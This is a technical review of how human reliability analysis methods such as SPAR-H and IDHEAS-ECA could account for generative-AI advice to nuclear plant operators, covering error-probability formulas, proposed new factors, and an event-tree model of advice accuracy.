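# Performance shaping factors for generative-AI advice in human reliability analysis

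## How human reliability methods turn working conditions into error probabilities

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying how people can fail at a task in a hazardous system and estimating how often they will. Most of the methods come from nuclear power, but analysts also use them in aviation, rail, chemical plants and medicine. The main output is the human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a crew fails at a particular task when it arises. An analyst calculates the HEP by starting from a standard value and adjusting it for working conditions, such as how much time there is, how readable the displays are and how well the operators know the situation. Some methods call such a condition a performance shaping factor (PSF) and others call it a performance influencing factor, or "factor" for short.

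The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two methods for turning working conditions into error probabilities: SPAR-H, from 2005, and the newer IDHEAS-ECA. Both predate operators being able to ask a language model what is wrong with the plant. The NRC first set out IDHEAS-ECA in February 2020, and the report that now defines it dates from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Since 2023 several authors have proposed new factors for the accuracy of AI advice, the quality of its explanations, the transparency of its interface, and the operator's AI literacy and trust. An analyst can use a new factor only if it has a definition, a set of levels and a number for each level. The numbers also have to fit the method's arithmetic, which differs considerably between SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA.

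### Human failures in a plant's risk model

A nuclear plant's risk model, called a probabilistic risk assessment, maps how a disturbance could lead to reactor core damage. Each path is a chain of failures, and each failure has a probability. Many of these failures are mechanical, such as a valve sticking or a diesel generator not starting. A human failure event is a failure in which people do not take a necessary action or take it too late.

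NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* works through two cases in full, one of which is feed and bleed cooling. In a pressurized-water reactor, the steam generators can carry heat away from the core only while pumps supply them with water. If every supply fails, the operators' last resort is to pump cold water straight into the reactor circuit and let the hot water and steam out through relief valves. The human failure event is failing to start this in time, and its human error probability (HEP) goes into the model beside the pump and valve failures.

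A hypothetical example shows how much the human error probability (HEP) can affect estimated risk. Suppose a plant loses all its feedwater once in 10,000 years, and operators then fail at feed and bleed 2 times in 100, an HEP of 0.02. That sequence leads to core damage once in 500,000 years. If a confusing display raised the HEP to 0.2, the same sequence would lead to core damage once in 50,000 years, even with no change to the equipment.

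An operator's error becomes a human failure event only if the crew does not recover from it in time. If an operator misreads a gauge but notices and still opens the valve in time, the error is not a human failure event. So before estimating anything, the analyst writes down what counts as success, which cue should prompt the crew to act, and how long they have. Likewise, a wrong answer from an AI assistant is relevant to the risk model only if the crew acts on it, or loses time over it, and does not recover.

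### SPAR-H: a nominal rate and eight multipliers

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), set out in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman et al., 2005), is simple enough to do on a paper worksheet. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly et al., 2011) divides the work into five steps: classify the task, rate the factors, calculate the human error probability (HEP), account for dependence on earlier failures, and apply a minimum value.

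The analyst classifies the task as diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis has a nominal HEP of 0.01 and action a nominal HEP of 0.001. "Diagnosis" here covers all cognitive processing, from interpreting confusing readings to simply deciding to act, while "action" covers only the execution. Whaley and colleagues, relying on earlier work by Boring and Blackman, trace the 0.001 to error rates for tasks such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Since operators rarely act without thinking first, analysts include both parts by default and add the two results. Advice from an AI system would mostly affect the diagnosis part, which has a nominal HEP ten times that of action.

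The analyst then rates eight factors. Each has a handful of levels, and each level has a multiplier. These are the values for a plant operating at power:

| Factor | Multipliers for diagnosis | Multipliers for action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | inadequate: failure certain; barely adequate 10; nominal 1; extra 0.1; expansive 0.01 | inadequate: failure certain; just enough 10; nominal 1; at least 5 times the time required 0.1; at least 50 times 0.01 |
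| Stress | extreme 5; high 2; nominal 1 | same |
| Complexity | high 5; moderate 2; nominal 1; obvious diagnosis 0.1 | high 5; moderate 2; nominal 1 |
| Experience/Training | low 10; nominal 1; high 0.5 | low 3; nominal 1; high 0.5 |
| Procedures | not available 50; incomplete 20; available but poor 5; nominal 1; diagnostic or symptom-oriented 0.5 | not available 50; incomplete 20; available but poor 5; nominal 1 |
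| Ergonomics/HMI (human-machine interface) | missing or misleading 50; poor 10; nominal 1; good 0.5 | same |
| Fitness for duty | unfit: failure certain; degraded 5; nominal 1 | same |
| Work processes | poor 2; nominal 1; good 0.8 | poor 5; nominal 1; good 0.5 |

The HEP is the nominal value times all eight multipliers. For a diagnosis task in which the interface is poor and everything else is ordinary, seven multipliers are 1 and one is 10, so the HEP is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. A misleading interface would give 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and a good one 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The HEP is therefore 100 times higher at the worst level of this factor than at the best. If the poor interface also hampers execution, the HEP for the action part is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, and the HEP for the whole task is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11.

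Because these multipliers are so large, the result depends heavily on how sparingly analysts assign them. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to rate a factor only if they have enough information to judge it and it drives performance in the case at hand. All other factors stay at 1. They also warn against counting one difficulty twice. A complex task takes longer, so an analyst may rate both complexity and available time negatively when only one is the real problem. The problem is time if the crew has five minutes to act, and complexity if the crew faces several malfunctions and contradictory indications. An analyst may rate both negatively only when each would hurt performance on its own.

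Multiplication has an obvious defect, which is that the product can exceed 1. Poor HMI (10), incomplete procedures (20) and high stress (2) multiply to 400, and 0.01 × 400 is 4, which is not a probability. Gertman and colleagues therefore prescribe a correction whenever three or more factors are negative, meaning that their multipliers are above 1. With N for the nominal HEP and C for the product of all the multipliers:

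HEP = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

For the example, this gives 4 / 4.99, or about 0.80. The formula multiplies the odds of failure by C, whereas the uncorrected version multiplies the probability. Odds can grow without limit while the corresponding probability stays below 1.

The cut-off at three negative factors means that worse conditions can lower the calculated HEP. With a poor interface and low experience, a crew's HEP for diagnosis is 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, or certain failure. If the crew is also under high stress, the third negative factor triggers the correction, and the HEP falls to 2 / 2.99, about 0.67. This matters for anyone adding a ninth or tenth factor to SPAR-H, because every extra factor makes it easier to reach three.

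The analyst then raises the HEP if the same crew has already failed at an earlier task in the sequence, since such failures tend to occur together. Finally, if several favorable ratings have made the result implausibly low, the analyst replaces it with a minimum value.

### IDHEAS-ECA: failure modes, base probabilities and weights

IDHEAS-ECA also produces an error probability, but its method is longer. The analyst divides the human failure event into critical tasks, meaning tasks whose individual failure would make the whole action fail, and identifies the mental steps each task requires. The NRC distinguishes five. Detection is noticing cues or gathering information. Understanding is using that information to work out what is happening. Decisionmaking is choosing or planning a response, action execution is carrying it out, and interteam coordination is the joint work of separate groups,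 such as the control room crew and the operators in the plant. The failure of any of these steps is a cognitive failure mode.

Each failure mode generally presupposes that the earlier steps succeeded. Failure of understanding, for example, presupposes that the crew has picked up the right cues. An operator who reads every gauge correctly but accepts a wrong explanation of the readings has failed at understanding, not detection. SPAR-H would put both detection and understanding failures under diagnosis.

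Each of the 20 factors has a list of attributes, which are specific ways it can make a task harder. The human-system interface factor has fifteen, including alarms that do not stand out from a crowded background and controls without labels. For each failure mode, the analyst picks the attributes that apply rather than rating each factor on one overall scale.

Three of the factors set the base probability. They are scenario familiarity, information availability and reliability, and task complexity, and their attributes have HEPs of their own. For a failure of understanding, a scenario that operators have trained on but seldom meet has an HEP of 0.01. An unfamiliar one has 0.1, and an extremely rare one, on the order of the Fukushima accident, 0.3. The three values combine as the chance that at least one of three independent things goes wrong:

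P(base) = 1 − (1 − P(information)) × (1 − P(familiarity)) × (1 − P(complexity))

When none of the three poses any difficulty, the base error probability falls to its minimum, which is 0.0001 for detection and action execution and 0.001 for the other failure modes. The NRC assumes that a crew whose members check one another's work can do no better than this.

The other 17 factors enter as weights. A weight is a ratio, the error rate with the attribute present divided by the error rate without it. If people misread a display 2% of the time under good conditions and 6% of the time when it is hard to pick out, the weight is 3. The weights do not multiply one another. Each contributes only its excess over 1:

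P(failure mode) = P(base) × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / Re

The bracket can be written as 1 + Σ(w − 1). Re is a divisor that accounts for recovery, the chance that the crew catches and repairs its own mistake. It stays at 1, which gives no credit for recovery, unless the analyst can show that there is a way to correct the mistake, a cue would reveal it, someone is responsible for watching for that cue, and enough time would remain. The NRC offers no standard values above 1 and warns that the base HEPs and weights already reflect people checking their own and each other's work.

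In an example diagnosis under this method, the crew has trained on the scenario but seldom meets it (0.01), and key pieces of information conflict (0.05). Complexity adds nothing, so the base probability of misunderstanding is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595. The relevant displays are scattered around the room and the system's behavior is hard to predict, and each of these conditions has a weight of 2. The bracket comes to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which raises the probability to about 0.18. If the weights were multiplied, as in SPAR-H, the bracket would be 4 and the result 0.24. The difference is modest with two small weights, but with five weights of 10 the bracket would be 46 by adding and 100,000 by multiplying.

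The last step combines the probabilities for the failure modes into one for each critical task, then combines those for the tasks into Pc, the chance of failing through a cognitive error given enough time. Pt is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available, and the overall HEP is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt). For the time required, the NRC recommends a skewed (lognormal) curve, because most crews finish at around the same time while a few need far longer. Pt assumes that people work at a normal pace. The feeling of being rushed is one of the 17 weighted factors and counts toward Pc. An assistant that operators stop to consult could therefore affect Pc by changing what they conclude and Pt by changing how long they take to conclude it.

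### AI advice and the factors that already exist

AI advice, in this setting, is a diagnosis, recommendation or answer from a generative model that an operator may accept or reject. Operators can err by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). Suppose a tube in a steam generator has ruptured, so that reactor coolant is leaking into the steam circuit. The crew sees pressure and water level falling in the reactor circuit, which would fit several kinds of leak. If the assistant reports a broken pipe inside the containment building and the operators accept that diagnosis, they have over-relied on it. If the assistant correctly names the ruptured tube but the operators dismiss it because they have already settled on the broken pipe, they have under-relied on it. In both cases, they respond to the wrong accident. Reducing one error can increase the other,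 since training that teaches operators to doubt the assistant will also lead them to doubt it when it is right.

Neither method has a factor with either name. Several existing factors come close, and how far they will stretch depends on their wording.

The SPAR-H factor closest to generative-AI advice is Ergonomics/HMI. Gertman and colleagues define it to include displays and controls, the quality and quantity of information from instruments, and the operator's interaction with the equipment. They also include the adequacy of computer software, which is the closest this 2005 method comes to covering a language model. The level "missing or misleading" applies when instruments are inaccurate or do not support the diagnosis. Experience/Training covers years of experience and whether the crew has trained on this type of accident, how long ago, and on which systems. The threshold between low and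 nominal experience is roughly six months. The factor does not list knowledge of how an advisory tool fails. Procedures covers the existence and use of formal operating procedures for the task. An assistant that retrieves and summarizes procedures might fall under this factor, but an improvised answer is hardly a formal procedure.

IDHEAS-ECA has finer divisions. Its factor for information availability and reliability concerns "the information needed for personnel to perform critical tasks": whether it is there to be perceived, on time, and to be relied on. System and I&C transparency (I&C is instrumentation and control) deals with "the impact of the design logic of systems and I&C on human performance", and in particular with operators who err because they do not understand how a system works. The human-system interface factor covers poorly designed displays and controls, and also good ones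 that fail to support the crew in a situation the designers did not foresee. Training includes work experience, the type of event and the time since the last session, much as in SPAR-H. The attributes that lie nearest to AI advice have these values:

| Factor | Attribute | Failure mode | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information availability and reliability | conflicts in key information | understanding, decisionmaking | base HEP 0.05 |
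| Information availability and reliability | key information misleading or inaccurate | understanding, decisionmaking | base HEP 0.3 |
| System and I&C transparency | behavior hard to predict because the system is complex or opaque | understanding | weight 2 |
| System and I&C transparency | failure modes not transparent to personnel | understanding | weight 2 |
| Human-system interface | inconsistent interpretation of displays | understanding | weight 5.7 |
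| Human-system interface | unclear division of functions between human and automation | action execution | weight 9 |
| Training | little training or experience with the limits and failure modes of information sources | detection | weight 14 |
| Training | no training in seeking confirmation before dismissing critical data | understanding, decisionmaking | weight 10 |

Some of these attributes appear to fit AI advice well. Training on the failure modes of an information source is close to what people now call AI literacy, and it has one of the largest weights in the table. But that weight applies only to detection, while an operator who believes a wrong diagnosis fails at understanding or decisionmaking. The row on conflicting information overlaps with an attribute under task complexity, "conflicting information, cues, or symptoms", which has an HEP of 0.1 for understanding. If an AI assistant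 contradicts the instruments, an analyst could use either attribute, and one would give a result twice as high as the other. Using both would count one problem twice, which the NRC warns against.

The methods also differ in how an analyst could credit an assistant for correct advice. In SPAR-H, an analyst can rate the interface "good", which halves the HEP. IDHEAS-ECA has no weights below 1, so a helpful condition can lower the HEP only by removing or easing an attribute that would otherwise raise it, or occasionally through the recovery divisor. An assistant that resolves conflicting readings could take that 0.05 off the base. In a familiar scenario with clear and complete information, there is no such attribute to remove, so good advice does not change the HEP, but bad advice can still raise it.

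## Which AI factors have been proposed, and whether existing factors could serve

An analyst accounting for a language model in the control room can extend the closest existing factor or add a new one. HRA researchers have discussed this choice since 2023, mostly in short conference papers, and they disagree. Most of them consider AI or automation in general.

The main exception is *Nuclear AI Wiki* (Hildebrandt, 2026), a set of linked web pages that condenses six reports on AI agents in nuclear plants. Hildebrandt works at the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) in Norway. The fifth report, on HRA, concludes that analysts need four new factors, according to the wiki's *Report 5* page. The full report does not appear to be publicly available.

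Three other papers bear on control rooms. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, look for places where AI could fit into existing methods. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether AI creates any new kinds of human failure. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2024), in *Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms*, propose factors that describe the automation in control rooms that use screens and computerized procedures instead of panels and paper.

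Researchers in transport and process safety have faced similar problems. *Review of human error assessment methods* (Abreu, Martins and colleagues, 2023) compares five HRA methods for operators who control ships from shore. *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) treats a driver and a self-driving car as a team, using a model of crew behavior called IDAC. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to staff who supervise driverless vehicles remotely. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri) analyzes a Boeing 737 MAX crash with Phoenix, an HRA method that traces failures back to their causes. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) calculates accident probabilities for an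 automated process plant with human backup.

| Work | Host method | Factors named | Levels or multipliers | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abreu and colleagues, 2023 | SPAR-H and four older methods | information overload, situation awareness, skill degradation, boredom; possibly automation complacency and under-reliance | only those in existing methods | remote control of ships |
| Wen, 2023 | IDHEAS | 15 existing factors, none new | ranges of error probability | process control automation |
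| Skogstad and colleagues, 2024 | several, chiefly SPAR-H and Petro-HRA | existing factors for HMI, complexity, training and teamwork | only those in existing methods | AI in general |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 | none in particular | level of automation, automation transparency, trust in automation, situation awareness | none | automation in digital control rooms |
| Correa-Jullian and colleagues, 2024 | IDAC | existing individual, situation and team factors, applied to driver and car | none | automated driving |
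| Correa-Jullian and colleagues, 2025 | IDAC | existing factors, plus system maturity and resource availability as separate factors for the machine | none | automated driving |
| Hildebrandt, April 2026 | SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA, ATHEANA | AI system reliability, operator trust calibration, AI-operator communication quality, recommendation correctness or specificity | illustrative values only | generative AI |
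| Bye, July 2026 | methods that start from the human | none | none | AI in general, including language models |
| Jafarli and Al-Douri, 2026 | Phoenix | existing factors, none new | only those in existing methods | aircraft automation |

None of the new factors has a usable scale, so an analyst cannot use them to rate an explanation as poor, or an operator's AI literacy as low, and read off a multiplier. None of these works treats AI literacy as a separate factor, although Skogstad and colleagues would cover some of it under training. Explanation quality comes under Hildebrandt's communication quality and under transparency in Cheng and colleagues' paper, in both cases without levels. Outside HRA, the literature review *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023) divides explainability further, into aspects such as the level of detail and whether users can trace the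 evidence behind an answer.

Language models have also been studied as tools for the HRA analyst. Hildebrandt, in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, discusses how they could take over parts of the analysis. Expert reviewers in *From Checklists to Chatbots* found that such models mixed up concepts from different HRA methods and left out required steps. Stein, in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, worries that safety reviewers may check less for themselves once they have AI to help. These papers bear on how far one can trust an HRA, but they do not provide a factor for the operator's error probability.

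### Fitting AI into existing factors

Skogstad and colleagues give the fullest explanation of how existing factors could serve. They draw on their own experience and on interviews from a research project on risk regulation, and report no experiment. They point out that in many HRA methods the analyst does not consider which technology an operator uses, only whether it works well and whether it helps or hinders the operator.

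An AI assistant could come under the interface factor, since SPAR-H's Ergonomics/HMI factor and its equivalent in Petro-HRA, a method for the petroleum industry, both include software. The assistant could also count toward task complexity, or toward experience and training if operators do not know how to work with it. If people came to see an AI system as "more like a person than software", it might even belong under teamwork, which Petro-HRA rates separately, though in 2024 Skogstad and colleagues thought this sounded like science fiction.

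They do not choose among these options, and the choice affects the result. In a hypothetical SPAR-H diagnosis with a nominal HEP of 0.01, the assistant's long, hedged answers confuse the crew. An analyst who rates the interface as poor gets 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, while one who attributes the confusion to moderate complexity gets 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. If the assistant is helpful instead, an analyst who rates the interface as good gets 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, while one who decides that the assistant has made the diagnosis obvious uses the complexity factor and gets 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. In both cases, the estimates differ fivefold only because the analysts rated different performance shaping factors.

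Skogstad and colleagues object more basically that nobody set these values with AI in mind. A badly placed gauge is a problem on every shift, but an assistant can give a clear, correct answer one day and an equally clear, wrong one the next, and a single rating for the interface has to cover both. In static HRA, the analyst rates the conditions once for a defined scenario. If analysts keep using it at all, Skogstad and colleagues say the ideal would be new factors and new task types designed for AI.

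Skogstad and colleagues doubt that static ratings can capture gradual change. As an AI system improves, operators may check it less, lose practice and react more slowly, until their supervision is only nominal. The system may also keep learning after the analysis is finished, which would soon make the analysis out of date. This second concern applies less to a language model that stays fixed between updates, though each update would still be a reason to review the analysis. Skogstad and colleagues suggest that AI may be a good occasion to move to dynamic HRA, which simulates how people and plant behave as a scenario unfolds.

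Analysts may well apply the existing factors to AI advice anyway. Skogstad and colleagues note that people in many industries still use numbers from THERP, a method published in 1983 for the control rooms of the time, with much newer technology.

How well existing factors cover new problems also depends on the method. Abreu and colleagues checked five methods against four problems that earlier research had identified for remote ship operators: information overload, poor situation awareness (not knowing what is happening around the ship), loss of skill, and boredom. They found that SPAR-H covered overload and loss of skill only indirectly, and the other two not at all. HEART, an older method that also multiplies a nominal error probability, had numbers for all four, though it covered situation awareness only in part. One HEART condition, "a mismatch between perceived and real risk", could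 arguably describe an operator who trusts an assistant more than its accuracy justifies.

Jafarli and Al-Douri use existing factors, such as training, stress, attention and communication, to explain the crew's errors in the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. After a sensor failed, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots' training had not covered MCAS. Jafarli and Al-Douri calculate, for example, that high stress and degraded attention raised the probability of operating the control column incorrectly from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

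That analysis needed no AI-specific factor, but this is weak evidence that AI advice needs none. Jafarli and Al-Douri knew how the flight had ended, and Skogstad and colleagues consider such after-the-fact analysis much more straightforward than prediction. MCAS also moved the aircraft rather than giving advice. The pilots were fighting it, whereas operators using a language model may believe a plausible wrong answer and not question it. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave the failure modes of AI systems to future work.

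Wen goes further and combines human and machine failures in one calculation, still without adding a factor. "AI" here mainly means conventional process control, with its sensors, controllers and shutdown systems. The machine failures include sensor failure, with a probability of 0.105 to 0.215, and loss of power, at about 0.075. For human failures, Wen uses 15 of the 20 IDHEAS factors and gives each a range of error probabilities, such as 0.03 to 0.15 for system transparency and 0.036 to 0.045 for training. A Bayesian network, which links causes to effects through conditional probabilities, combines the human and machine probabilities. For a vessel that separates gas from liquid, the calculated probability of an accident is about 8 in a million in the best case and 110 in a million in the worst.

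These results depend on conditional probabilities that Wen set using expert knowledge, and some look odd. In Wen's example, the probability of an error is 0.021 with noise alone and 0.1 with heat alone, but noise and heat together make an error certain. If they were independent causes, the combined probability would be about 0.12. Wen's model shows that one calculation can include both existing factors and machine failures, but those failures are mostly broken parts, which do not give the operator a wrong diagnosis.

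### Whether AI creates new kinds of human failure

Bye, who also works at IFE, accepts that digital controls and automation may have created new failure modes that HRA has to cover. Bye's answer to whether AI adds any more is "Maybe not". Bye thinks a person's role in relation to the technology matters more than how engineers have built it.

An HRA method that starts from what the operators have to do can describe the mistake a crew makes when it believes a wrong diagnosis, without mentioning AI. Bye says that most modern methods start there. Suppose an assistant that follows hand-written rules and one that is a language model both give the crew the same wrong diagnosis, a broken pipe instead of a ruptured steam generator tube. A crew that believes the diagnosis makes the same mistake with either assistant.

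Bye's argument does not settle how often failures occur. Two technologies can cause the same failure at very different rates, and a factor should capture that difference. Bye gives a reason to expect such a difference. Engineers can validate many machine-learning systems to some extent, because the same input gives the same output, whereas a language model may make up an answer. AI engineers may be content with 94% correct answers, but Bye says nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. An analyst could therefore agree with Bye about failure modes and still need new values for the conditions that lead to them.

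Bye also narrows down where these values would matter. The "control loop" consists of the functions that directly influence the plant in real time, and includes the operators. A language model that helps engineers search old incident reports is outside the loop, and the engineers have time to check what it finds. If operators consult the same tool during a disturbance, it is inside the loop, and Bye would hold it to the same requirements as any other advisory system there. Mistakes made outside the loop can still do harm, because a design or maintenance error may leave a hidden fault for operators to deal with later. Bye reports that many analysts are discussing whether such faults will become more dominant.

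### Factors carried over from automation

If operators treat AI advice much as they treat automation, factors developed for automation are an obvious place to look. Cheng and colleagues reviewed research on four parts of digital control rooms: on-screen controls, computerized procedures, information displays and alarm systems. They found many studies of interface problems but few of the automation behind the interface, such as how tasks are divided between it and operators, or how much operators trust it. They say existing HRA methods cover trust only in connection with organizational culture, teamwork and resources. The closest they found to a factor for trust in automation was one in Phoenix for a team's confidence in its information.

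Cheng and colleagues borrow a causal chain from research on automated vehicles and ships. The level of automation and its transparency influence the operator's trust and situation awareness, which in turn influence whether the operator manages to take over when the automation fails. The system may detect that it cannot handle the situation and prompt the operator to take over, or it may give no warning, leaving the operator to notice the danger unaided. Cheng and colleagues leave the strength of each link and the way to measure trust to further research.

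Only part of this chain applies to AI advice. On the ten-level scale of automation that Cheng and colleagues use, the computer gives no help at level 1 and ignores the human at level 10. An assistant that only recommends would be at levels 2 to 4, where the computer offers a set of options or suggests one. Its operators never hand over control, so they cannot fail to take it back. The link between higher automation and more takeover failures, which comes from vehicles and ships, is therefore of little relevance to them. Failure without warning is more relevant, because a language model may give a wrong diagnosis without any sign of error, and the operators then have to find the error themselves.

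Correa-Jullian and colleagues apply factors designed for people to the machine as well. In their 2024 paper, a driver's attention corresponds to how a car's electronics divide computing resources among tasks. Experience corresponds to the data and testing behind the driving system, and bias to flaws in its training data, algorithms or sensors. Stress applies only to the driver. The 2024 paper calls the machine's counterpart to experience "system maturity" and the condition of its sensors and computing capacity "resource availability". The 2025 paper proposes both as factors in their own right.

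An analyst could treat an AI assistant in the same way. It would have its own error probability, which would depend on how its developers had tested it and on the conditions at the time. The risk model would include this probability alongside the operator's HEP instead of using it to multiply the HEP. That seems a cleaner way to represent a wrong answer than treating it as a bad working condition. But Correa-Jullian and colleagues acknowledge that team cohesion is hard to relate to a machine, and that factors fixed during design, such as risk tolerance, may be hard to quantify. They are more optimistic about factors that engineers can track during operation, such as computing load and delays.

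### Extending the three nuclear methods

Hildebrandt argues that SPAR-H, IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA all need structural changes before they can cover AI advice. ATHEANA is an older NRC method that looks for "error-forcing contexts", meaning situations in which a wrong action is likely because it appears to be right. The Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 3* page counts the lack of AI-specific HRA parameters among eight gaps in the NRC's regulatory framework. The Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* page compares the methods as follows:

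| Method | How to extend it | Handles three-way dependence? | Best suited for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H | add multipliers | no | screening and calculating HEPs |
| IDHEAS-ECA | add AI-specific failure modes | partially | detailed cognitive analysis |
| ATHEANA | add AI-related error-forcing contexts | yes | finding dangerous scenarios |

"Three-way dependence" means that a crew's chance of failure depends on whether its previous action was right, whether the AI's recommendation is right, and how the crew responds to it. SPAR-H has five levels of dependence, but according to the Nuclear AI Wiki's *SPAR-H* page, they only link one human action to the next. Suppose a crew has already mistaken a ruptured tube for a broken pipe. SPAR-H then raises the HEP for the crew's next task. If an assistant now correctly names the ruptured tube, the crew has a chance to recover if it believes the assistant.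 If the assistant repeats the crew's mistake, recovery becomes less likely. SPAR-H's levels of dependence don't distinguish between these cases.

Hildebrandt would therefore add branches to the plant's risk model. On the Nuclear AI Wiki's *PSA Integration* page, each decision with AI advice has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the advice is right and whether the operator follows it, so over-reliance and under-reliance are represented separately. A single multiplier could average over the four outcomes, but it would hide the trade-off between them. An analyst could not tell, for instance, whether training operators to be more skeptical had prevented more errors than it caused. This is the best argument for going beyond existing factors, and neither Skogstad and colleagues nor Bye addresses it.

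Hildebrandt considers IDHEAS-ECA the most natural method to extend, partly because it includes a function that the wiki calls "teamwork". If the method already covers how crew members work together, an assistant could be treated as another crew member. However, the NRC calls this function "interteam coordination" and uses the term to mean work between separate groups, which does not closely describe one operator asking an assistant a question.

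The better reason to prefer IDHEAS-ECA is that it separates failure modes from the conditions that make them more likely. The Nuclear AI Wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA* page treats the AI's reliability as a condition and automation bias, in which an operator follows a wrong recommendation without evaluating it independently, as a failure mode. In SPAR-H, both would have to become multipliers on the same HEP. But Hildebrandt applies the distinction inconsistently, since the *PSA Integration* page lists automation bias as a factor. Hildebrandt also places the failure mode under decisionmaking, but it may belong under understanding, for which IDHEAS-ECA has separate values, because an operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis has already failed at understanding.

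The IDHEAS-ECA page lists three other failure modes as specific to AI. In alert fatigue, operators stop paying attention after too many unhelpful messages. In mode confusion, they misjudge what the AI is doing or how confident it is. In reconciliation failure, they accept or dismiss the AI's assessment without finding out why it differs from their own. Much of this already occurs with ordinary automation, which supports Bye's position. Cheng and colleagues' list of known problems in digital control rooms includes mode errors, overload from dense alarms, and indicators that operators miss because they rely too much on automation. Reconciliation failure has no direct counterpart on that list, but IDHEAS-ECA already has attributes for conflicting information. The case for new failure modes is therefore weaker than the case for new branches in the risk model.

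The wiki is also inconsistent about which factors to add. The *Report 5* page and the Nuclear AI Wiki's *Performance Shaping Factors* page both list AI system reliability, trust calibration and communication quality, but the remaining factor is "recommendation correctness" on one page and "recommendation specificity" on the other. The *SPAR-H* page mentions only reliability and trust. Correctness overlaps heavily with reliability, which Hildebrandt defines as the probability that the advice is correct, so an analyst who used both would risk counting the same weakness twice. Specificity is a separate property, since a precise wrong answer may mislead operators more than a vague one.

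The wiki also makes a smaller error in its references, where it gives the report number of IDHEAS-ECA as NUREG-2199. The correct number, NUREG-2256, appears in an NRC-funded evaluation of the method's technical basis by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL).

Hildebrandt recommends using ATHEANA to find the dangerous scenarios, then IDHEAS-ECA to work out how operators would fail in them, and then SPAR-H to calculate the HEP. But according to Hildebrandt, SPAR-H is the only one of the three that cannot handle three-way dependence at all. IDHEAS-ECA also produces HEPs, so an analyst could stop there and keep failure modes separate from conditions throughout. The new factors would still need values, and as of April 2026 Hildebrandt knew of no data from nuclear operators working with AI that could supply them.

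## Accuracy of the advice

An assistant that names the right fault in 95 out of 100 simulated tube ruptures has an accuracy of 95% on that type of task. When a tube ruptures at a real plant, the assistant gives one diagnosis, which is either right or wrong. The diagnosis may be specific, identifying the steam generator and including an instruction to isolate it, or vague, mentioning only a possible leak.

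Hildebrandt has proposed a factor for each of these properties. "AI system reliability" is the assistant's accuracy on a given type of task, as the Nuclear AI Wiki defines it. It varies with the subject, the complexity of the task and the information available to the assistant, and Hildebrandt notes that analysts cannot get it from operating records as they can equipment failure rates. The Nuclear AI Wiki's summary of the HRA report lists "recommendation correctness" without defining it, but the term presumably means that the particular recommendation is right. "Recommendation specificity" is whether the assistant gives specific guidance that operators can act on or only a generic observation.

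Correctness is whether the advice is right in a particular event, and reliability is the probability that it is right, so an analyst needs only one number for both. Specificity affects what the crew does with the advice. Hildebrandt includes it in the definitions of both accuracy and communication quality, so an analyst who used both factors could count it twice.

### A branch in the event tree

Generative AI that is 95% accurate gives the crew right advice in most events and wrong advice in a few, whereas glare makes every reading on a screen a little harder. Accuracy therefore works better as a probability in an event tree than as a performance shaping factor. An event tree is the diagram of branching outcomes that a risk model uses to calculate the chance of an accident.

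The four outcomes that the Nuclear AI Wiki distinguishes are the branches of this tree:

| Advice | Operator's response | Outcome according to Hildebrandt |
|---|---|---|
| right | accepts | success |
| right | rejects | potential error (under-reliance) |
| wrong | accepts | potential error (over-reliance) |
| wrong | rejects | success through independent judgment |

The two successes are not guaranteed. A crew that accepts the right diagnosis can still operate the wrong valve, and one that rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. It is safer to give each half of the tree its own error probability. If a is the assistant's accuracy, e₁ the chance that the crew fails after right advice and e₂ the chance that it fails after wrong advice, then:

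HEP = a × e₁ + (1 − a) × e₂

The following example uses invented values. Without an assistant, the crew has an HEP of 0.01. Correct advice halves it to 0.005 (e₁), and wrong advice raises it to 0.30 (e₂).

| Accuracy (a) | Contribution of right advice | Contribution of wrong advice | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00475 | 0.01500 | about 0.020 |
| 0.983 | 0.00492 | 0.00510 | about 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 0.00495 | 0.00300 | about 0.008 |
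| 1 | 0.00500 | 0 | 0.005 |

An assistant that is right 95% of the time doubles the crew's HEP. One that is right 99% of the time lowers it by a fifth. The break-even accuracy is about 0.983, because right advice lowers the HEP by 0.005 and wrong advice raises it by 0.29, which is 58 times as much. The assistant has to be right 58 times for every time it is wrong, and 58/59 is 0.983. With h for the unaided HEP, the general formula is:

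Break-even accuracy = (e₂ − h) / (e₂ − e₁)

Hildebrandt reports a preliminary analysis in which small changes in the AI's assumed reliability made a large difference to the estimated risk. This follows from the formula. In the example, each percentage point of accuracy changes the HEP by about 0.003, nearly a third of the unaided value.

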